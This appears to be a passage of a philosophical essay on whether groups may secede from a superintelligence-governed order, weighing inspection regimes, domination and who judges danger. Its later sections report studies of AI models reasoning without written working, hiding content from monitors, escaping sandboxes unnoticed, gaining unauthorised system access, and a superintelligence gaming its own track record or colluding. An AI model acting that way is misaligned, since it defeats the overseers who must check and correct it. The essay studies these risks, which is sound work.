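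Followers of this view disagree about what it takes to control a power. Some think clear and reliable rules are enough. Others think the people under the power must control it themselves. Pettit illustrates this with a woman who gives a friend the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice. The friend has power over her, but she set the terms. A region that helped to write the inspection rules would be closer to her position than one that was just given them.

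Even public, fixed rules may leave a seceding group almost nothing to decide. So it also matters whether the rules deny the group what it left to obtain. A cap on computing might barely affect a group that left to protect its language, but it would defeat the purpose of one that left to build its own advanced AI. People who left to be governed by humans could accept human inspectors, but perhaps not an AI that reads their officials' messages.

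This purpose test comes closest to what voters care about, but it is easy to abuse. Voters have mixed reasons, and leaders can exaggerate whichever reason conflicts with the conditions. Some purposes also shouldn't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a minority committed to slavery, as many white Southerners were before the American Civil War, and says such a group has no moral complaint if it cannot live by that value without its own state. A group that left to make weapons of mass destruction would have no complaint either.

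### The reply that every state accepts limits

Defenders of strict conditions can reply that all states face limits and remain sovereign anyway. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all countries at peace with Germany. The Permanent Court ruled against Germany in 1923, saying that the right to enter into international agreements "is an attribute of State sovereignty". A state that uses its sovereignty to make a promise hardly loses that sovereignty by having to keep the promise. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* describes this reasoning as a way around the tension between sovereignty and international rules.

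Pettit gives a deeper version of this reply. He thinks a people is entitled only to "sovereign liberties", meaning choices that every people could exercise at the same time. These exclude attacking others and adding unilaterally to shared harms, and his examples of such harms include the rise of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A region that let its laboratories leak dangerous germs would be doing something worse. On this view, a ban on making such germs takes away nothing that anyone had a right to.

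The reply is convincing about acts that endanger others, but conditions usually restrict more than those acts. A cap on computing that prevents a dangerous training run may also prevent weather forecasting and drug design. A treaty also leaves enforcement at home mostly to the state that signed it, whereas the seceding region's former ruler would check its compliance. The order's right to forbid a plague weapon does not determine how closely it may watch everyone who could make one.

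### Where each test draws the line

The table applies the three tests to the five levels of checking.

| Level of checking | Central powers | Interference at will | What the group left for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | All remain | Possible, as for any neighbour of a singleton | Kept |
| Border controls | Remain if the order searches on its own side | Searches could become a blockade | Kept, unless the group wanted much more computing |
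| Declared computing with periodic inspection | Remain | Depends on what may follow a breach | Lost if a cap stops a group that wanted advanced AI |
| Resident inspectors | Remain if inspectors only report | Greater if inspectors can give orders | Human government survives |
| Continuous AI monitoring | Lawmaking and foreign relations lose their independence | Very great | Lost for people who wanted privacy or distance from AI |

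Under the central-powers test, resident inspectors are compatible with a real right to secede, but continuous monitoring is not. Many states already admit nuclear inspectors and remain states. Continuous monitoring of computers would include those used by ministers, judges and diplomats, and a government cannot bargain with a neighbour that reads its drafts.

Non-domination does not correspond to any one level on this scale, because the levels measure how much the order knows, while domination depends on what it can do. A region with no inspectors would still be dominated if the superintelligence could intervene whenever it suspected danger. The region would be freer with inspectors in every risky laboratory, under a clause that let them stop only a few named experiments. Continuous monitoring is the exception, because an AI that knew everyone's plans would be very well placed to manipulate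 them, and Pettit counts manipulation as interference.

Under the purpose test, whether a condition leaves a real right to secede depends on why the group wants to leave. People who want human government could accept resident inspectors, but a cap on AI would defeat the purpose of people who want advanced AI of their own, even if no inspector ever visited.

Closer inspection can also leave a group with more freedom. A cautious order will insist on removing a cluster of 10,000 chips if nobody can see what it is used for. With inspectors in place, the region can keep the chips and use them for medicine. A region might sensibly choose more inspectors and looser limits.

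### Dependence on the power it left

A ban on advanced AI may harm the region's independence more than any inspection would. Suppose, for illustration, that the order's economy grows by 10 percent a year with advanced AI and the region's by 2 percent without it. If they start with equal incomes, people in the order will be about four and a half times as rich after twenty years and nearly ten times as rich after thirty. The region would need the order for medicines, software fixes and probably help in an epidemic, and many of its young people would leave.

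Once a seceded group's hospitals ran on the order's models, every minister would know that a quarrel with the order might disrupt care, even if the order never made a threat. And if officials used those models to help draft a budget or a school curriculum, the AI they had left would again influence how they governed.

The region would be more dependent than small countries are today. Slovenia does not make its own advanced chips, but it can buy them from several countries and is free to try making them. The region would have only one supplier and would be banned from making its own. Its dependence would be less of a loss because it already depended on the order before it left, but that is a poor answer to people who left to become independent.

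Pettit worries about the same thing in foreign aid. A single benefactor can make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill, so he wants aid to come from many states and to restore a country's own capacity. Several measures would apply that advice here:

- The order could hand over the recipe for a drug and the equipment to make it, instead of shipments of pills.
- It could give the region a fixed AI model to run on its own machines, after removing dangerous abilities, so that nobody could switch it off from outside.
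- Regions that had left could supply one another.
- The cap could rise over time, so that the region could use what the order had used some years earlier.

A rising cap seems the most valuable of these, because a fixed one harms the region more every year. The delay would have to be long enough for the order to prepare defences against the older models. For some abilities, such as designing germs, perhaps no delay would be long enough, and the ban would have to stay. The region would then depend on the order for that kind of work, but not for everything that uses AI.

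### Terms that a group cannot refuse

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they remained states. The region would not have that choice, because if it refused the order's conditions, it would stay under the order's rule.

A region's signature is weaker evidence that it accepted the conditions freely if it signed under threat of being refused recognition. Pettit distinguishes limits that a state chooses to endorse, as in a treaty, from limits that others impose on it, and he counts a threat to withhold recognition among the ways to dominate a people. The *Wimbledon* judgment is a troubling precedent. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles because the Allies would otherwise have resumed the war, yet the Court treated its promise as an exercise of sovereignty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained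 it by an unlawful threat or use of force.

Whether the order's terms amount to a threat depends on what it already owed the region. If the region had a right to leave freely, the order is withholding something that belongs to the region until the region meets the terms; otherwise, it is offering something extra. Remedial and plebiscitary theorists will therefore disagree about whether the same agreement was coerced, and studying the negotiations will not settle the question.

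A more useful test than the region's signature is whether the order could justly enforce a condition against a neighbour that had never agreed to it. A ban on growing a pandemic germ would pass, and so would inspection of the few laboratories able to grow one, if nothing less intrusive worked. A demand for trade privileges, or for a base like the one Cuba granted the United States, would fail. The order can impose conditions that pass without the region's consent, but any others require real consent, which the region can give only if it has a tolerable alternative.

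The order could create the alternative by publishing a minimum set of terms on which any qualifying group could leave. A group that wanted more, such as a larger cluster or access to the order's models, could negotiate for it and still leave on the minimum terms if the talks failed. The terms could be less demanding for groups that the order had wronged, in line with Bossacoma Busquets, since people fleeing serious abuse are the least able to refuse bad terms.

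### What would keep conditions compatible with the right

Conditions are easier to reconcile with a right to secede if they have a narrow purpose, use the least intrusive means, apply equally, expire or come up for review, include compensation, and give the region a say in changing them. A superintelligence would find some of these requirements easier to meet than a human government would, and some much harder.

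A narrow purpose must name a specific danger. Austria's promise was so broad that fifteen judges split almost evenly over whether a customs union broke it. Rost describes three ways a superintelligence's power can grow even under precise limits. Legislatures hand over more subjects because it handles them well, a crisis pushes it beyond its mandate, or the boundary between subjects proves unclear. Rost's remedies are a constitution that is hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance and an independent body to settle boundaries. A superintelligence could keep to its purpose better than a human inspector in one respect, because it could examine a whole laboratory, report only whether anyone had run a forbidden experiment, and erase the rest. But it would also notice more ways a harmless activity might lead to a dangerous one, which would give it more reasons to widen its search.

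Schücking (1923), a German judge who dissented in the *Wimbledon* case, stated the principle behind least intrusive means when he wrote that a treaty right over foreign territory "should limit as little as possible the sovereignty of that State". If a power meter is enough to show that a computing cluster is within its limit, nobody should read its files. A superintelligence could probably invent less intrusive checks than any government has, but the region would have trouble knowing whether the superintelligence had looked for them.

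Following the same rules it sets for a seceding region is harder for a superintelligence than for a state. It could accept the region's limits on biology, but it could not obey a ban on superintelligence, because it is one.

It would be easy to review a region's limits but hard to make the order commit to doing so. According to Wehberg, most legal writers allow a party to demand revision of a treaty in good faith when circumstances have changed enough, but not to end or alter it alone. That rule would protect both sides, since the region could not drop a limit alone and the order could not tighten one alone. A superintelligence could re-examine the evidence every day with little effort. But human governments also reconsider because new people take office. Roman dictators had to step down after six months, and Rost thinks this worked while they had only a limited advantage over everyone else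 and faced consequences if they stayed, but nobody could impose consequences on a singleton.

Compensation is the easiest of the six conditions to meet, because an order with advanced AI would be very rich. It could afford to meet even Nozick's standard. It should pay in things that make the region less dependent, such as factories and training.

A real say in the terms would be the hardest to secure. The European Union lets national parliaments object that a proposed law belongs at national level. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposed regulation on collective action, enough to force a review, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal. But the Commission was free to keep it, and said it had withdrawn it because governments did not support it. The region would need something stronger, such as a veto over any permanent tightening of the limits. The order could still tighten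 a limit by itself for thirty days in an emergency, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. Even a veto might do little to protect the region if the superintelligence could persuade its leaders to agree to anything, so the region might require a public vote after a long delay.

Pettit advises weaker states to combine against stronger ones, and regions that had left could likewise negotiate together. The first region to leave would have nobody to combine with, but it could ask for a clause giving it any better terms a later region obtained.

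## Who may judge that a group is too dangerous to leave

An AI-governed order would have a good reason to refuse exit only if the danger were great enough, and somebody has to decide whether it is. The superintelligence would know more than anyone else about the region's laboratories. But it would be deciding whether its own subjects may leave its rule, on evidence they might be unable to check. It would also have the capability it forbade them to build.

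### Judging one's own case

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) treats bias as a main reason for having governments. People without a government have to judge their own quarrels. Locke thought that self-love made them favour themselves and their friends, and that anger made them punish others too harshly. A shared judge solves this problem, but an absolute monarch does not, because subjects have nobody to appeal to when the monarch is a party to the dispute. Locke thought people would be better off with no government than under an absolute monarch, since without a government anyone who judged badly would at least have to answer to everyone else.

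People who accept the rival-capability objection accept a similar bargain. They rely on a superintelligence that could already destroy them to protect them from regions that might one day be able to do so.

The conflict of interest is worst when a group wants to leave because it thinks the superintelligence has gone wrong, since the superintelligence must then judge an accusation against itself. If it did have a hidden flaw, the people who had noticed it would be an obstacle to its plans, and it might sincerely classify them as dangerous.

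### The double standard

Critics have long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. In 1998, months after India tested nuclear weapons, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He objected that five states relied on nuclear weapons for their own security while telling everyone else to do without them. Those five states are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so any of them can veto the Council's response to a state that leaves the treaty.

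The usual defence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that the spread of nuclear weapons makes everyone less safe, including states that do not have them. This is a good reason for a ban, and it applies equally to engineered germs and rival superintelligences, but it does not show that whoever holds the weapon should decide who else is likely to misuse one. The treaty reduces that problem because an international agency does the inspecting, the five recognised nuclear powers often disagree with one another, and a state can refuse to join. A singleton would have no rivals, and the region could not refuse to join an order that already governed it.

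### The case for letting the superintelligence decide

Locke worried about self-love, anger and revenge, and a superintelligence might have none of them. It would have no election to win and no career to protect, and it would hardly need the region's taxes. It would also be much less likely than Pakistan's commanders in 1971 to imagine a foreign plot or to take a request for independence as a betrayal.

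A superintelligence might also forecast far better than any court. Human judges hear from a few witnesses and rarely understand microbiology. A superintelligence could study every laboratory record, compare the region with thousands of others, and apply the same standard to all of them.

The realistic alternatives to a superintelligence as judge also have interests, as the European Community's uneven treatment of Croatia and Macedonia showed. If a wrong decision could kill a billion people, it would be hard to defend choosing a less accurate judge for the sake of a procedure that looks fairer.

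This is a strong reply, but a superintelligence without a state's motives could still have others. Rost cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies tend to acquire and keep power. Even a benevolent ruler might be biased in this way. If it wanted to protect people and could do so better inside its borders, it would have a reason to keep them there.

Being right also doesn't give anyone the authority to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost illustrates the point with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult the program, with warnings about its limits, but could not let its scores determine a sentence. A superintelligence could likewise advise a human panel on whether a region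 was dangerous. But few panel members would dare to overrule it if a mistake could make them responsible for a billion deaths, so the superintelligence could end up making the decision.

### How a fairly accurate judge can mostly refuse harmless groups

Suppose that 1 in 100 groups that want to leave would build something catastrophic, and that the judge is right 95 percent of the time about both dangerous and harmless groups. Most of the groups the judge refused would be harmless, because far more harmless groups than dangerous ones would apply. The table shows the results for 10,000 groups and adds a stricter judge that refuses only 1 harmless group in 1,000.

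| | Right 95 percent of the time about both | Wrongly refuses 1 harmless group in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous groups refused | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless groups refused | 495 of 9,900 | About 10 of 9,900 |
| Share of refused groups that were dangerous | 16 percent | 91 percent |

In general, if *b* is the share of all groups that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous groups that the judge refuses, and *f* the share of harmless groups that it refuses, then the share of refused groups that were dangerous is

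*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *b*, which nobody knows because no region has ever left an AI-governed order. If only 1 group in 10,000 were dangerous, the figure for the stricter judge would fall from 91 percent to about 9 percent.

Refusal might still be right even when most refused groups are harmless. If a dangerous group would kill 15 percent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, then letting a group leave when it has a 16 percent chance of being dangerous means an expected loss of about 190 million lives. Most people would probably accept keeping two million people in the order against their will to prevent that.

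But the same reasoning applies to the groups that the judge cleared. In the first column of the table, five of the 9,410 cleared groups were dangerous, so each cleared group carries an expected loss of about 640,000 lives. A judge that looked only at expected deaths might refuse these groups as well, and it would refuse every group if the imagined harm were large enough.

If tiny chances of disaster justify forcing a region to stay, they could also justify the region's refusal to live under the superintelligence. A one-in-a-million chance that the superintelligence would kill everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and its subjects might think the true chance is much higher.

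A more defensible standard would count only the added danger from leaving that inspection or a ban on particular experiments could not remove. It would also require evidence about the group itself, such as an order it placed for a dangerous organism, and not just statistics about regions with biotechnology industries.

### Why the judge's accuracy is hard to test

If the judge refuses to let a harmless group leave, the group can never show that it would have been harmless. To find out how often the judge makes this mistake, the order would have to randomly choose some of the groups it would otherwise refuse, let them leave, and inspect them closely.

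Measuring how often the judge wrongly refuses harmless groups would also take many cases. If it made no mistakes about 3,000 groups known to be harmless, people could be 95 percent confident that it wrongly refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 such groups. But if every region had two million people, the world would have only about 4,000 regions, so secessions alone could hardly provide enough cases.

People could test the superintelligence on easier forecasts instead, such as which laboratories will have accidents next year. Success would be encouraging, but the superintelligence might still forecast rare catastrophes badly. Rost adds that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess its record. For example, it might cause accidents it had predicted or prevent ones it hadn't.

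### Accountability before and after force

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to make governments answer for such judgements. They thought preventive war could be justified only within an institution that had rules for it. Their scheme works as follows:

1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
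2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review.
3. Afterwards, an impartial body examines whether each side's statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, either the states that attacked or the states that opposed the attack face sanctions.
5. If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own reviews before and after.

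Unusually, those who block action are also accountable. A government that did so for selfish reasons, and was wrong about the danger, would face consequences.

The philosopher Steven Lee disputed the argument in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), which he called a moral critique. A careful procedure would not answer McMahan's objection that the people attacked may have done nothing to become liable. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane returned to whether the Security Council is a legitimate judge of force across borders, and looked for ways to supplement it.

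How well the scheme would work against a superintelligence depends on what the superintelligence claims. If it claims that a freezer in a named building holds an engineered germ, human inspectors could open the freezer after a raid without having to follow the superintelligence's reasoning. They would need to reach the building first, or at least watch the raid, because a superintelligence could plant evidence. But if it refuses exit because it predicts that the region would build a germ within twenty years, there would be no freezer to open, so the review afterwards would have nothing to examine.

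Another problem is that nobody could impose sanctions on a singleton. The order could commit in advance to automatic consequences, such as immediate independence and compensation for any region it had wrongly restrained. Those would work only if the superintelligence's design made it keep the commitment. Other regions could be the contracting parties, but they would still be the singleton's subjects.

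### A duty to negotiate

Canada's model is less ambitious. After Quebec narrowly voted against independence in 1995, the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the province could leave unilaterally. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court held that Quebec could not, under either Canadian or international law. But it also held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate.

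The judges held that Quebec could not use its referendum to dictate terms, because negotiations would be hollow if secession were already guaranteed, and that the rest of Canada could not ignore the vote. Neither the majority in Quebec nor the majority in Canada as a whole would override the other. The talks would have to cover the national debt, borders and the rights of minorities, including indigenous peoples, and they might fail.

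The Supreme Court of Canada declined to supervise talks on Quebec's secession because it would not have all the information the politicians had, and because it thought courts were badly suited to telling tough bargaining from bad faith. It expected other states to act as a check, since they would be more likely to recognize Quebec if it had negotiated properly and Canada had been unreasonable.

That left open who would decide whether a majority was clear. In 2000 the federal parliament gave the House of Commons that power, and Quebec's legislature responded with a law under which a simple majority was enough, so each side made itself the judge. The duty to negotiate remains untested, because no province has voted to leave. In October 2026, about 75 percent of voters in Alberta chose to remain in Canada, and 25 percent voted to move towards a binding referendum on separation.

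Under a similar duty, the region's 70 percent vote would oblige the superintelligence to give reasons, consider terms and explain why lesser measures would not work, rather than simply announce that the region was dangerous.

But an AI-governed order would lack most of what makes the duty effective in Canada. Quebec's negotiators could understand the federal government's arguments and hire economists as good as Ottawa's. A region trying to leave the order would face an AI negotiator better informed about the region's bargaining position than its own ministers were. If the ministers asked an AI for advice, the order might well have supplied that AI. Under a worldwide order, there would also be no foreign state to reward the region for good conduct by recognising it.

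### Limiting the judge's mandate

Rost sets five conditions that define what he calls bounded superintelligent authority, though he does not claim that anyone could meet them:

- the superintelligence has a defined role alongside other levels of government;
- a constitution limits it to a specified domain;
- national, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else;
- human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role;
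- its authority must come up for renewal at regular intervals.

His examples of a suitable domain include watching for existential risks and checking compliance with treaties, so judging whether a group is too dangerous to leave could be one too. An order that accepted these conditions would have to give up some of its final power, because humans could dismiss the judge. That would answer much of Locke's complaint, provided humans could dismiss the judge in practice.

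Rost doubts that they could, because the usual checks would fail together. A central bank may deliberate in private, but legislators can question and replace its governors, and anyone can see whether inflation is on target. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligence, every check depends on people's ability to evaluate what it does. A panel that could not tell whether a refusal was sound would learn little from questioning the superintelligence and would not know when to suspend it. People would also have no measure like the inflation rate for checking refusals, because nobody sees what a refused region would have done if it had left.

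He suggests that several superintelligences might check one another. Suppose two judges are each right 95 percent of the time, and the order refuses exit only if both agree that a group is dangerous. If their errors were independent, they would refuse about 25 of 9,900 harmless groups instead of 495, and the share of refused groups that were dangerous would rise from 16 percent to 78 percent. But about ten of every hundred dangerous groups would be allowed to leave instead of five. The second judge would add nothing if both had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes, and the two might also collude.

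### Whether people can check an AI's reasoning

All three proposals would work better if people could see how the superintelligence reached its conclusions. Current AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and monitors, usually other AI models, read it for signs of trouble. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

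Monitorability is getting worse. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported AISI's tests of leading models before release. They found that many of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the main results:

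- **Reasoning without writing.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes.
- **Leaving things out.** Recent models were better at omitting particular content from their written reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
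- **Escaping unnoticed.** Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so the last figure amounts to unnoticed escapes in about 16 percent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor had access to its actions but not its reasoning. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

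OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, is more encouraging. It found that most leading models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. A weak monitor also became better at overseeing a stronger model when it had more computing power to think with. This matters because anyone overseeing a superintelligence would be the weaker party.

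These experiments show that people cannot assume an AI's written reasons are its full reasons, and that the problem has grown as models have become more capable. They do not show that a future ruler would deceive anyone. In the tests of omission and escape, researchers had asked for the behaviour, and AISI gives no figure for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. But models sometimes misbehave without such instructions. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent days gaining unauthorised access to OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

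A superintelligence might also work quite differently from these models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that new designs could let models reason, or communicate with one another, in internal signals instead of words, which could quickly make them much harder to monitor. Redwood wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, on how far their designs allow this. People who expected to live under an AI would have even more reason to demand such reports, and would have to do so before it took power.

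Better monitoring might still not be enough. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could see but not follow. The 2026 experiments are about the first problem, which better tools or different designs might fix. If a superintelligence judged a region by methods beyond human understanding, even a complete and honest record of its thinking would not help the region's lawyers.

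### Acting only on claims that people can check

People can sometimes check a conclusion without understanding how anyone reached it, as with the germ in the freezer. An order could therefore let the superintelligence search for dangers by any method, but refuse exit only on the basis of claims confirmed by human inspectors, some chosen by the region.

The superintelligence could at present prove only that the region of two million people has computing, a biotechnology industry and plans for a small army. Those facts would justify inspectors and limits on certain experiments, but not a finding that the region was too dangerous to leave.

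This rule would sometimes make the order ignore a true warning. If the superintelligence forecasts as well as its defenders expect, some of the predictions that no one can check will be correct, and ignoring one could lead to an enormous number of deaths. The order could reduce that risk by letting an unconfirmed warning justify a short delay and a thorough search. If the search found nothing, the delay would end, even if the superintelligence still predicted the danger.
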